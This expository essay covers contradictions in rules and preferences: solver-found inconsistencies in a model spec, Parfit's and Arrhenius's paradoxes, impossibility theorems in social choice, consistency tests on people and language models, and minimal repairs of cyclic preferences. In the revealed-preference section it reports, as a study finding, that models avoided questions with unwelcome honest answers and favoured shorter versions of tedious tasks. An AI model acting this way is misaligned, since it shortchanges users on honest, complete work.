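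Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that testing models' behaviour can be an unreliable way to find contradictions. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and a real contradiction can go unnoticed if they all resolve it in the same way. They therefore examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec, dividing it into 405 rules and sorting these into 32 groups of related rules. Each group contained only rules with the same level of authority, because higher levels already take precedence under the Spec.

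Claude Opus 5 then checked the document for inconsistencies, as a solver would. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, show that two rules applied and that no response could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers asked for inconsistencies without these requirements, it reported 221, of which only three were real. The reviewers found that exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document resolved most of the others.

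In one confirmed conflict, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will process the translation. Under one rule, the model should carry out such tasks without comment, but under another, it should point out false premises. In another case, a local law might require the model to omit something and forbid it from mentioning the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to tell the user.

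In a third, less convincing case, a user describes behaviour that put their child at risk, then writes "Tell me I'm not a bad mom". According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. This pair would fail von Wright's test for permissions, but the model can obey both rules by not giving the reassurance. The researchers count rules as inconsistent only if no response satisfies both, so this case doesn't seem to qualify.

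OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally. The document may contain other conflicts, because the method compares two rules at a time and would miss a conflict among three, like the one between the robot's rules about talking and flashing lights.

### Contradictions that appear only by proof

An attentive reader could find the conflict between the care robot's rules. Moral principles can also conflict in ways that become visible only after several steps of reasoning. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which compares populations of different sizes. In the following version, a welfare level above 0 means that a life is worth living:

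| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10 and 10 people at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | 20 people at 8 | 160 | 8 |

The argument has three steps:

1. A+ is at least as good as A. It has the same ten people, who are just as well off, and ten more whose lives are worth living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, it is reasonable to think that adding worthwhile lives can't make an outcome worse.
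2. B is better than A+. As *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) explains, this is hard to deny, because B has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality.
3. Therefore, by transitivity, B is better than A.

We can repeat the argument. Adding 20 people at 3.2 to B and then equalizing everyone's welfare at a slightly higher average gives 40 people at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and reduces everyone's welfare by a fifth. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at about 1.07, and after twenty there are more than ten million at about 0.12. By the same reasoning, each of these populations is better than A. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, there is a better one whose members all have lives barely worth living. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, most philosophers agree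 with Parfit that this conclusion is unacceptable.

Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lists the claims that produce the paradox. In simplified form, they are:

- Mere addition: adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a population worse.
- Equality: if two populations are the same size, one with a higher average and more equality is better.
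- Transitivity: "better than" and "at least as good as" are both transitive.
- Quality: a large population with excellent lives is better than any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living.

These claims are much like a minimal unsatisfiable subset, because we can satisfy any three of them by giving up the fourth. The following table shows three ways of ranking populations, with Z as the population after ten rounds:

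| Ranking by | A | A+ | B | Z | Claim given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 140 | 160 | 10,995 | Quality |
| Average welfare | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1.07 | Mere addition |
| Welfare of the best-off person | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1.07 | Equality |

The remaining option is to give up transitivity and keep the other three. But then the rankings form a cycle from A through A+, B and the later populations back to A, and no utility function fits them.

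Another possible way out is to leave some populations unranked. Perhaps A+ is no worse than A only because we can't compare them. In that case, B can be better than A+ without being better than A, just as someone can prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint without preferring it to pistachio. But we still can't say that A is *better* than B. If A were better than B, then since B is better than A+, A would also be better than A+, and adding the ten people would have made things worse after all.

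Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, translated the paradox into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, so that they could vary the assumptions and see when the contradiction disappeared. They argue that we can weaken transitivity without abandoning it. One weaker requirement, acyclicity, forbids only cycles in which every step is a strict improvement. It allows A to be better than B, B to be better than A+, and A+ to be no worse than A. However, the contradiction remains under another weaker requirement, the interval order condition, which allows for differences too small to notice.

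### Arrhenius's theorem

Giving up mere addition may look like the easiest solution. But Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that don't depend on it. The theorem in Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, states that no ranking of populations satisfies all of the following conditions (in rough form):

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
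- General non-extreme priority: a slight benefit to one person never outweighs a very large benefit to enough other people.
- Non-elitism: it is at least as good for one of the best-off people to be slightly worse off if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of people with lives not worth living such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many.
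- Weak quality addition: adding some group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The last condition is meant to avoid what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population with excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of the terrible lives and enough others barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept it. For example, ten people with welfare of 10 each have a total of 100. Ten people at −10 and 2,001 people at 0.1 have a total of 100.1, so the second population counts as slightly better.

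We can avoid the contradiction by accepting the Very Repugnant Conclusion or by rejecting one of the other conditions. Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's impossibility theorems*, examines a less obvious assumption, that welfare comes in small steps. If the next level below an excellent life were much worse, "slightly worse off" would mean a large loss, and non-elitism would be harder to accept. But Thomas argues that Arrhenius's results still hold if we weaken some of the conditions.

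A forum post, *What if Ethics is Provably Self-Contradictory?*, raises the possibility that results like these mean ethics is inconsistent. The theorem shows only that at least one of the five conditions is false, or that there is no correct ranking of populations. Similarly, the conflict between the care robot's two rules does not show that nursing is inconsistent.

### Searching for impossibilities

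Arrhenius needed ingenuity to find these theorems, but in some fields a computer can search for similar ones. One such field is social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a single decision. In its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets all three of these conditions: the group prefers x to y whenever everyone does, the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always decides.

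In 2009, Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin proved the theorem in a new way. They first showed by hand that if a method worked for more people or more options, one would also work for two people and three options. Each person can strictly rank three options in six ways, so two people have 36 combinations of rankings. Even if the group's ranking must also be strict, there are 6³⁶ possible methods, or about 10²⁸. Their solver ruled out all of them in less than a second.

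Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used the same approach to study how people should rank *sets* of outcomes when they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg had proved in 1984 that two natural principles conflict:

- Dominance: adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes it worse.
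- Independence: if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both doesn't reverse their order.

The two principles conflict, although they seem compatible. Suppose there are six prizes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and the ranking of sets is complete and transitive. It first follows that a set is exactly as good as the set containing only its best and worst members. For example, {1, 2} is better than {1} by dominance, so adding 3 to both shows that {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. Similarly, {2, 3} is worse than {3}, so adding 1 to both shows that {1, 2, 3} is at most as good as {1, 3}. The two sets are therefore equally good. The same argument works for larger sets.

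The contradiction now takes five steps:

1. Suppose {4} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 1 to both, {1, 4} would be at least as good as {1, 2, 5}.
2. Filling in the middle prizes, {1, 2, 3, 4} would be at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Dominance rules this out, because 5 is better than everything in the smaller set. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}.
3. By dominance, {4} is better than {3, 4}, which is better than {3}. So {2, 5} is better than {3}.
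4. Adding 6 to both, {2, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 6}.
5. Filling in the middle prizes again, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. Dominance rules this out too, because 2 is worse than everything in the smaller set.

Geist and Endriss took 20 principles of this kind from the literature and had a solver search about a million combinations of them, with up to eight outcomes. They proved that, for principles with a certain logical form, a contradiction with a few outcomes also holds for any larger number. The search found 84 impossibility theorems, each of which fails if we drop any of its principles. One involves principles that a 2000 paper had claimed were consistent. Another researcher corrected the mistake in 2003, but nobody noticed until this search that the principles were impossible to combine.

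Minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are contradictory sets of conditions that become consistent if any one condition is removed, help people understand a solver's proofs. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) mentions an earlier case in which a solver reduced more than three million conditions to 55. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) turned a minimal subset into a proof of about 400 lines, which the proof assistant Isabelle could check without relying on the solver.

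Researchers still find new theorems this way. Eberl and Lederer (2026) used a solver to show that, with four or more options, no method of combining rankings can treat all voters alike, respect unanimous preferences and prevent voters from gaining by misreporting their rankings. They also checked the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

### What a solver can't settle

No known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly. With 300 true-or-false statements, there are more possible combinations of true and false than atoms in the observable universe. Modern solvers avoid trying most of these combinations and often solve very large problems, but some much smaller problems still take too long.

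First-order logic has a more basic limit. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved results implying that no program can determine, for every set of first-order sentences, whether it is consistent. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find the contradiction in an inconsistent set, but it may never end if the set is consistent. Suppose an army has at least one officer, and its code requires every officer to report to someone more senior. Only an army with infinitely many officers could comply. A program that tried armies of one officer, then two, then three would never find one that worked, and a search for a contradiction would never find one either, because the code is consistent. We can tell that this code is consistent, but no program can do so for every consistent code.

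Even if the solver answers immediately, the formulas may not mean what the author meant. Suppose we had translated the care robot's rules as S → ¬T and A → N, with T for "the robot is talking" and N for "the robot is announcing the alarm aloud". The solver would find no conflict when an alarm goes off while the patient is asleep, because the formulas don't include the fact that announcing something aloud involves talking. We would have to add N → T. On the other hand, perhaps the author meant only that the robot shouldn't talk in the patient's room. It could then announce the alarm in the corridor, and our original translation would have created a conflict that wasn't in the rules.

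The word "unless" causes similar trouble. Suppose a robot must open the curtains when asked, unless the patient is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) notes that earlier translations read "unless" as "or", which leads to logical problems when a rule has several exceptions. Even with one exception, "the curtains are open or the patient is undressed" allows the robot to open them while the patient is undressed. If another rule requires open curtains at eight o'clock, the solver will miss a conflict that the rule's author would care about. Treating the rule and its exception as two separate commands creates a conflict that the original rule didn't have. "When asked, open the curtains" and "when asked by someone undressed, keep them closed" contradict each other whenever an undressed patient asks. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) avoids both problems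 by writing out each case in full, so that the command to open the curtains applies only when no exception does.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a translation is right. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* did this for part of its argument, using Lean, another program that checks proofs, to show that the solver's formula expressed the intended principles. This was possible because the principles already had exact definitions. The rule about talking while the patient sleeps has no exact definition, so someone has to ask its author whether it applies in the corridor.

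## What do the tests find in people and in AI models?

Economists have tested large numbers of ordinary people with GARP, the no-cycle condition on purchases. Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited participants for *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) from a representative panel of more than 2,000 Dutch households.

Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. As Choi and colleagues explain, the computer drew a random budget line for each round, showing which combinations the participant could afford. If the line ran from 100 blue tokens to 50 red ones, each red token cost two blue ones. On another line, blue tokens might be more expensive. The choice has the same structure as buying rice and beans, but 25 rounds with changing prices gave people many more chances to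 contradict themselves.

Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, reports the scores of 1,182 participants on Afriat's efficiency index. The median was 0.93, so the choices of half the participants would fit a utility function if we tolerated waste of up to 7% of the budget. A quarter of the participants scored at least 0.998, which is almost perfect, and another quarter scored 0.808 or less.

Choi and colleagues found that consistency was higher among younger people, men, and people with higher incomes or more education. Some of these gaps were small. Women's scores averaged 0.874 and those of people aged 50 to 64 averaged 0.863, compared with 0.881 for everyone, with a standard deviation of 0.141.

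People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency also had 15–19% more household wealth than others with similar income, education and family structure. Accounting for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results barely changed the difference. But this doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer, the way a money pump would. Careful people may both save more and pay more attention to the coloured accounts in the test.

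The score may not measure a general trait either. Economists have since compared people's choices between risky accounts with their food shopping, and found no correlation between the two scores. But inconsistency in shopping doesn't seem to be just noise, because in the daily purchases of a large, nationally representative Danish panel, it is systematically related to stress, anxiety and worry.

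### Rankings in language models

In 2023, economists gave GPT budget problems much like the Dutch ones and found its choices largely consistent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models to choose between them in pairs. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

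A model may choose x over y on some occasions and y over x on others. The researchers therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer looks for the averages and variances that best match the model's choices. The researchers then checked how well these utilities predicted other choices, which they had left out of the calculation.

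The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles were also rarer in larger models. The largest had them in fewer than 1% of random triples, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. More capable models came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

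These results don't show that the models' values are good. GPT-4o's utilities implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The results also don't show that the rankings are stable over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting. This kind of discounting leads to preference reversals, but the researchers couldn't observe them because they always offered the $1,000 immediately.

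The models in this study only had to say what they preferred. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, and picked and answered one from each pair. In another, it saw 720 pairs of professional tasks and started work on the one it picked. (To save money, the researchers cut the work off after a couple of hundred words, but the models didn't know this would happen.)

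The models had clear preferences. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when the work was tedious, like converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like writing metaphors. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.67). It isn't clear that a tedious task is bad for a model in any way, but the models' behavior matched their stated choices.

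### Position and wording

Some of the cycles may come from the order in which the options are presented. When two professional tasks were equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the first were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second.

Suppose a model always picks the first option, and we randomise the order. Its choices will form cycles as often as random choices do, even though it follows one simple rule.

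When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models. They still prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its cause. That makes sense if the concern is exploitation, since a trader who controls the order of the options could take advantage of the bias. But a cycle caused by position bias doesn't show that the model's values conflict, because a model may choose by order when it has no preference.

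When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always picking the first option. Averaging over both orders, which turns such cases into ties, also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

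But the model's behaviour with $3,000 is consistent with either a gap or a tie. The small-improvement test could help tell them apart, for example by raising the amount to $3,100.

Inconsistent answers may also come from the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. But *Alignment Revisited* (2025) reports that even minor changes of context can substantially alter the preferences a model expresses.

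The two findings may be compatible, because a change of context can change more than the wording. Wang and colleagues describe an example from *Alignment Revisited* in which a model first says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It must then imagine controlling a trolley that will kill five people unless the model diverts it towards one person or, in another version, two. A model could answer these questions differently without contradicting itself, just as Sen's guest can take the big apple in one situation and leave it in another.

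### Consistent rankings, inconsistent amounts

A model can rank options without cycles and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Every model scored above 0.95 for transitivity, where 1 is perfect, except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. The models also reliably preferred an investment that was better on both return and risk.

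The strength of these preferences was much less stable. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two often changed the odds of choosing one of the original pair over the other. Under the standard statistical theory of such choices, an AI model that picks A three times as often as B should still do so when C is added. None of the twelve models fully met this condition, even after the researchers corrected for position.

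Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested amounts in dollars. Some software asks a language model to judge what a user would like, estimates the user's utility function from the answers and then chooses on the user's behalf. This works only if the answers fit together. To check, Ford and colleagues gave models a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and asked two kinds of question:

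- Item question: what is the most this user would pay for flight A?
- Swap question: if A costs $220 and B costs $360, how much would B's price have to change for the user to be indifferent between them? A positive answer means that B could cost more, and a negative one means that it would have to be cheaper.

If a single utility function in dollars lies behind both kinds of answer, an offer is worth the item's utility minus its price. The answer to the swap question must therefore be

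(u(B) − price of B) − (u(A) − price of A).

Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for A and $500 for B. Buying A for $220 would leave the user $180 better off, and buying B for $360 would leave them $140 better off, so the swap answer should be −$40. If the model answers +$30 instead, the two kinds of answer disagree by $70, and the user would buy A based on the item answers but B based on the swap answer. We call this comparison the price check.

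The path check uses only swap questions. If exchanging A for B is worth $20 to the user, and exchanging B for C is worth $30, then exchanging A for C must be worth $50, because B's value cancels out. Suppose the model's answer is $10 instead. No utilities in dollars can fit all three amounts, but a test for cycles would miss the problem because the answers still imply that C is the best offer and A the worst.

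The researchers also ran a global test on all the questions about one user and one type of product together. The test finds the utilities that best fit the answers, then measures the typical error that remains (the square root of the average squared error). In the price-check example, the item answers value A at $400 and B at $500, but the swap answer implies that B is worth $170 more than A. The best fit values A at about $377 and B at about $523, which leaves each of the three answers about $23 off.

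A model's answers vary, so a small error would remain even if its average answers were consistent. The researchers therefore asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They then simulated 2,000 sets of answers that varied as much as the real ones but came from a single utility function. They rejected consistency only if fewer than about 1 in 180 simulated errors were at least as large as the real one. The threshold was this strict because each model took nine tests, covering three users for each of flights, apartments and hotels.

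Five of the six models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The following table shows the average error of the best fit, as a percentage of the listed prices, and how often each model failed the two local checks:

| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Failed path checks | Failed price checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% |
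| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% |

For GPT-5.5, these errors amount to about $15 on a flight, $52 on a month's rent and $106 on a night in a hotel. The hotel errors may be larger partly because the test had only three kinds of hotel room, so the computer had just three utilities to adjust to fit the answers to 23 questions. For flights it had 19 utilities for 38 questions, so it could fit inconsistent answers more closely.

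Qwen failed the fewest checks, but it had the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which would make a real disagreement harder to detect.

Most of the failed price checks would not have changed a decision. The two kinds of answer clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of each model's 48 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had six, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen had one each.

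But small errors can add up. In a separate experiment, the researchers divided four simple changes, such as a shorter flight, into smaller and smaller steps. GPT-OSS 120B's path answers differed from its direct answers by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen. The other models' errors also grew, though not always steadily.

Some failures may not be real contradictions. The tests assume that a dollar is always worth the same to the user. But a renter with a firm limit of $2,000 a month might pay at most $2,000 for either of two apartments, but still pay $150 more for the nicer one if both were cheap. A model that described this renter correctly would fail the price check. The researchers also used only one wording for each kind of question, so other wordings might give different results.

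Ford and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell from their study whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. People's stated prices are also known to depend on how the question is framed. The models' answers were about imaginary users, so they are evidence that the models judge other people's preferences inconsistently, but not much evidence about the models' own preferences.

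### Do models act on their rankings?

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models make decisions about medical diagnoses. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral would best explain the model's choices.

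Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, diagnosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected cost of 4p. A consistent decision-maker with these costs would rule the disease out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. A model that diagnosed the disease at 30% and deferred at 60% would not fit these costs, or any other positive costs for these errors and for deferring.

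The best-fitting costs matched 61% of the choices made by Llama 4 Scout, 73% for DeepSeek R1, and 75% or 82% for GPT-5, depending on how much it reasoned first. Even these moderate figures may overstate how consistent the models were, because in some settings they almost always deferred, and a model that always defers will fit any function that assigns no cost to deferring. When the researchers asked the models to state their own costs, the stated costs matched only 24% to 60% of their choices.

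The models became much more consistent when the question included their own earlier estimate of the probability. The best-fitting penalties then matched 85% to 100% of their choices. But those penalties had changed, and the models now acted as if deferring carried a larger one. This change is hard to justify, because repeating a model's own estimate gives it no new information about the patient. A model's choices can therefore fit one utility function well in one question format and a different one in another.

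Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven models using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes included saving the lives of people of different nationalities and adopting various policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the models' rankings were very consistent.

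Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the instructions, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the instructions named an outcome the model ranked high, and the other named one it ranked low. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

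Across 8,400 comparisons, the entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval (48.7% to 53.6%) includes 50%, so this result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

The models could do better, and the judges could recognise better work. When the researchers added a plea for more effort, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When it was something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

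The results show that we can't predict how hard a model will work for an outcome from how highly it ranks that outcome. The rankings could still be meaningful, since a conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. These models have very consistent preferences if a preference is only a disposition to choose one option when asked. But if a preference is also supposed to explain what an agent does when nobody is asking it to choose, a utility function that predicts 94% of a model's answers isn't enough to show that the model has preferences.

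## How can inconsistent values be repaired with the least change?

A useful repair makes an agent's preferences consistent while changing them as little as possible. Replacing them all with indifference would also make them consistent, but the agent would then have no reason to choose anything. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* states this as the mathematical problem of finding, among all consistent preferences, those nearest to the agent's inconsistent ones under a given measure of distance.

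Which repair changes the least depends on how we measure change, and several may tie. The pizza diner prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Of the six strict rankings of these toppings, three reverse one of the diner's preferences and three reverse two. If we count reversals, the first three rankings tie for the smallest change.

### Removing the fewest arrows

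Suppose we draw the preferences as arrows again. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024), the pseudonymous writer niplav measures distance by the number of arrows we would have to add or remove to get a strict ranking of all the options. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes. The paper proves that we can find all the nearest rankings in two steps:

1. Remove the smallest set of arrows that leaves no cycle. Computer scientists call this a minimum feedback arc set.
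2. Put the options in any order that fits the remaining arrows, and add the missing arrows.

This works because every strict ranking of n options has the same number of arrows, n(n − 1)/2. If we start with E arrows and remove m, we have to add n(n − 1)/2 − (E − m). The total number of changes is therefore 2m + n(n − 1)/2 − E, and m is the only part we can influence. (The Houtman-Maks index follows a similar idea, since it keeps as many purchases as possible.)

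The earlier post has an example with seven options, in which the agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, c to e, e to f, f to g, and g to b. The cycle runs through b, c, e, f and g, and giving up any one of its five preferences breaks it. But many pairs are still unranked, so several rankings fit what is left:

| Preference given up | Rankings that fit the rest |
|---|---|
| b over c | 29 |
| c over e | 4 |
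| e over f | 6 |
| f over g | 6 |
| g over b | 4 |

That makes 49 equally near repairs, although we can remove the contradiction in only five ways. The others arise because the method also fills every gap, including gaps between options the agent has never compared. Someone who accepts incomplete preferences could stop after step 1 and choose among the five.

The 2024 paper counts the nearest rankings for every possible set of arrows among up to five options, and for random samples with six and seven:

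| Options | Average number of nearest rankings | Share with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each extra option. Real people's preferences are probably less confused than random ones, because in a random set a quarter of the pairs have no arrow and another quarter have arrows in both directions. Even so, we shouldn't expect the smallest repair to be unique.

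The nearest ranking can also be hard to find. Seven options have 5,040 possible rankings, so checking them all is easy, but twenty options have more than 10¹⁸. The paper proves that finding even one nearest ranking is NP-hard.

Repairing one cycle at a time can create new ones. Suppose the pizza diner also prefers mushrooms to peppers and peppers to onions. If we notice only the original cycle, we might reverse the preference for mushrooms over onions. The diner would then have a new cycle, preferring onions to mushrooms, mushrooms to peppers and peppers to onions. Giving up the preference for onions over pineapple would have removed every cycle. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, similarly warn that fixing one inconsistency in beliefs can easily create others that we aren't looking at.

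We might also want a repair to leave unchanged the parts of an agent's preferences that were already consistent. Suppose someone ranks fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, and contradicts themselves only when comparing fruit with dairy products. It would be odd for a repair to change their ranking of fruit, but the nearest repair sometimes does.

No method can avoid the problem entirely without producing a huge number of repairs. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences among the three options on each of ten menus, and prefers every option on one menu to every option on the next. A consistent part of these preferences can include only one of the three preferences within each menu, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, consistent parts that are as large as possible. A single ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences within each menu, so it can contain at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024,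 of these parts. Keeping every part in at least one ranking would therefore take at least 58 rankings, or more than 3,300 with twenty menus.

### Repairing general preferences

People often state preferences as general rules. For example, someone might say they prefer fish to meat, but also that they prefer meat to fish with red wine. The general statement covers two comparisons, one with white wine and one with red. The narrower statement contradicts it about red wine.

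Removing arrows could leave this person with a preference they never stated, "fish over meat, but only with white wine". Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) therefore discard whole statements in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*. They consider two goals, discarding the fewest statements and losing the fewest comparisons. In the dinner example, discarding either statement meets the first goal, but only discarding the narrower one meets the second, because it loses one comparison instead of two.

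Both problems are at least as hard as finding a minimum feedback arc set. Rauer and colleagues' program avoids listing every cycle. It finds a few, calculates which set of statements would break them with the least change, and checks whether any cycles remain. If so, it adds these to the list and repeats the calculation.

The researchers tested the program on the combined preferences of three simulated agents. For the simpler kind of statement, repairs that discarded the fewest statements lost only 6% more comparisons than necessary on average, while repairs that lost the fewest comparisons discarded 61% more statements than necessary. Discarding the fewest statements therefore seems the better compromise. In the largest of these tests, with about 470 statements and 4,000 comparisons, the program took less than 90 seconds to find the repair that lost the fewest comparisons. A similar program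 that ignored the statements and searched for the fewest arrows to remove took more than 10,000 seconds.

Most people would repair the dinner preferences by treating the statement about red wine as an exception and keeping the general preference for all other dinners, but neither goal leads to this repair. A method would need to amend statements as well as discard them. People do this when they seek reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other. Rauer and colleagues are now working on methods that alter preferences.

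### Fitting the closest utilities

Counting arrows treats mild and strong preferences alike. If we know how strong each preference is, perhaps from what the agent would pay for each exchange, we can look for the utilities that match these strengths most closely. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method of this kind, now called HodgeRank, for combining voters' scores.

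Suppose someone prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. HodgeRank chooses the utilities that make the following sum as small as possible:

(u(A) − u(B) − 3)² + (u(B) − u(C) − 2)² + (u(C) − u(A) − 1)²

The differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to 0, whatever the utilities are. The strengths add up to 6, so the three differences must fall short of them by 6 in total. The sum of squares is smallest if each falls short by 2. This splits every strength into a consistent part and a circular part:

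| Preference | Strength | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The utilities A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0 produce the consistent part. The circular part has the same strength at every step of the cycle, so it doesn't favour any option.

We could instead drop the weakest preference, C over A, and keep the other two. Utilities of 5, 2 and 0 for A, B and C would then fit, and B would stay above C. The two methods give different results because dropping a preference puts all the error on that preference, while HodgeRank spreads it evenly over all three. Dropping C over A puts A 5 above C when the person had ranked it 1 below, an error of 6. HodgeRank's three errors of 2 also add up to 6, but their squares add up to 12, compared with 36 for the single error.

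If the agent has compared every pair, we can do the calculation by hand. For each option, we add the margins by which it wins, subtract the margins by which it loses, and divide by the number of options. A gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B gets (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C gets (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. A is again 1 above the others.

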